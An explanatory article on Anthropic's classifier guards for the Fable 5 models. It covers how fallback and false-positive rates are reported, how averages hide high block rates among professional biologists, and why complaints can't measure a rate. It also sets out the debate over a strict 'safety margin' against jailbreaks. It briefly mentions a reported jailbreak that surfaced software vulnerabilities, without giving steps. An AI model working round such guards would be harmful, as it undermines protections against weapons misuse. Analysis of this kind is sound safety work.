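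The later figures are all reductions, so they don't give the share of sessions that now fall back. Their baselines differ, so that share can't be reliably calculated by applying each reduction in turn to the original 5%, which would give less than 1%. The 60% reduction in September, for example, is for one coding product and is relative to Fable 5's previous safeguards, which Anthropic had tightened in June.

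The same percentage can refer to different things. In August, the 85% referred to the fall in all biology fallbacks. In September, Anthropic used it for harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine, while Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) applied it to medical or biology questions in general. Anthropic also described the 60% as a fall in false positives in one place and a fall in all interventions in another. Part of that fall came from permitting a task it used to forbid, which can reduce interventions without making the guard more accurate.

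Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards were still set more strictly than those of some other Anthropic models. According to the model's system card (Anthropic's safety report), they caused fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch but were more likely to trigger than Claude Opus 5's.

#### A low average and a high rate in one profession

An average fallback rate below 5% can hide a far higher rate in one profession, as with the crime writers in the earlier example. If professional biologists account for 2% of sessions and 90% of their sessions fall back, compared with 2% of everyone else's, the average is 3.8%. Anthropic's advice suggests a pattern like this. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, and on its help page it still tells users to expect high fallback rates in cybersecurity and advises against using the model for professional biology.

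The average may also fall because biologists stop using the model. If they do and nothing else changes, the rate in this example drops from 3.8% to 2%, although the guard is no more accurate. Anthropic could avoid this confusion by publishing separate rates by profession or task, with the number of sessions in each.

The system card counts a block as a false positive only if Anthropic didn't intend the guard to block that use. Anthropic did intend it to block a virologist's legitimate question about a dangerous virus, so the fallback counts as correct. This explains how the help page can list biology among the categories with the lowest false-positive rates and also advise professional biologists to use something else. The rate would be much higher if the labelling policy counted every block of a harmless request as a false positive.

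#### Why complaints can't estimate a rate

Complaints show what kinds of mistakes a guard makes, but not how often it makes them. A thousand complaints could come from 2,000 false blocks if users reported half of them, or from 100,000 if they reported one in a hundred. To calculate the false-block rate, the team would also need to know how many legitimate sessions there were. People who got a normal answer have no reason to post about it, and press coverage encourages others to look for failures. Users who received harmful help are even less likely to complain, so a team that tuned its guard on complaints alone would keep loosening it.

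A random sample of flagged sessions would show what share of the flags were mistaken, and a sample of unflagged ones would show some of what the guard missed. Anthropic introduced a 30-day retention period for this model's traffic, partly to identify and reduce false positives. This makes sampling possible but leaves only about a month of dialogues to replay. From September, eligible business customers could use the models with no data retention, so a sample from Anthropic's log would leave out sessions run that way.

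#### The argument over the strict setting

Anthropic mainly argues that a miss could be catastrophic. It says Fable 5 outperforms experts on some complex biological tasks and could give someone developing a biological weapon help they couldn't find elsewhere. Blocking a narrow list of weapons topics may no longer be enough, because well-funded attackers can disguise dangerous work as ordinary research. Some ordinary research also looks dangerous. Making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from work on snake venom.

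Anthropic therefore sets its guards to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. The margin also helps against jailbreaks, because an attack that gets slightly past the guard may reach only the harmless material in the margin. Anthropic says that waiting for a more precise guard would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including the many users who never ask about biology. A false block also inconveniences the user less than a refusal would, because another capable model answers after a fallback. Under the cost rule, the small harm from a false block and the very large harm from a miss both justify a low threshold.

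Critics argue that the guards' interventions hinder people doing valuable work, including the medical research that Anthropic describes as AI's greatest opportunity. Paying for the strongest model may be pointless for a biologist if a weaker one answers. Doctors and students also lost help with everyday questions at launch. The founder of a company that routes requests between models told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

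The change on 30 June gives critics a more specific objection. In Anthropic's own tests, less capable models could identify the same software vulnerabilities found through the reported jailbreak, and every model tested could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. Blocking the technique on Fable 5 therefore withheld little from attackers, who could use another model, but caused more false blocks for programmers. Anthropic would presumably reply that the safety margin works only if attackers can't enter it. It made the change while the US government was restricting access to the model.

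Critics had different objections. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* calls the visible filters sensitive and potentially frustrating but accepts that Anthropic is consistent in using them. It criticizes the hidden safeguard on developing language models more strongly.

Anthropic achieved the 85% reduction in August by rewriting the biology guard's constitution with advice from experts and retraining the guard. This changed the trade-off curve, so the reduction doesn't prove that the June threshold was wrong. With the June guard, a higher threshold might have let through much more dangerous material. If Anthropic is right that the new guard still generally catches harmful and dual-use research, the reduction shows that most of the biology fallbacks were unnecessary once a better guard existed.

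A more precise guard may not be enough for people whose work can't be distinguished from dangerous work by its wording. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes programmes through which organisations in biomedicine and cybersecurity can apply for Mythos, the same model as Fable with looser safeguards. The programmes give this group its own safeguard setting and verify applicants to stop attackers from claiming to belong to it. This seems the best answer to the professional critics' complaint, but it doesn't help researchers who are still waiting for approval.
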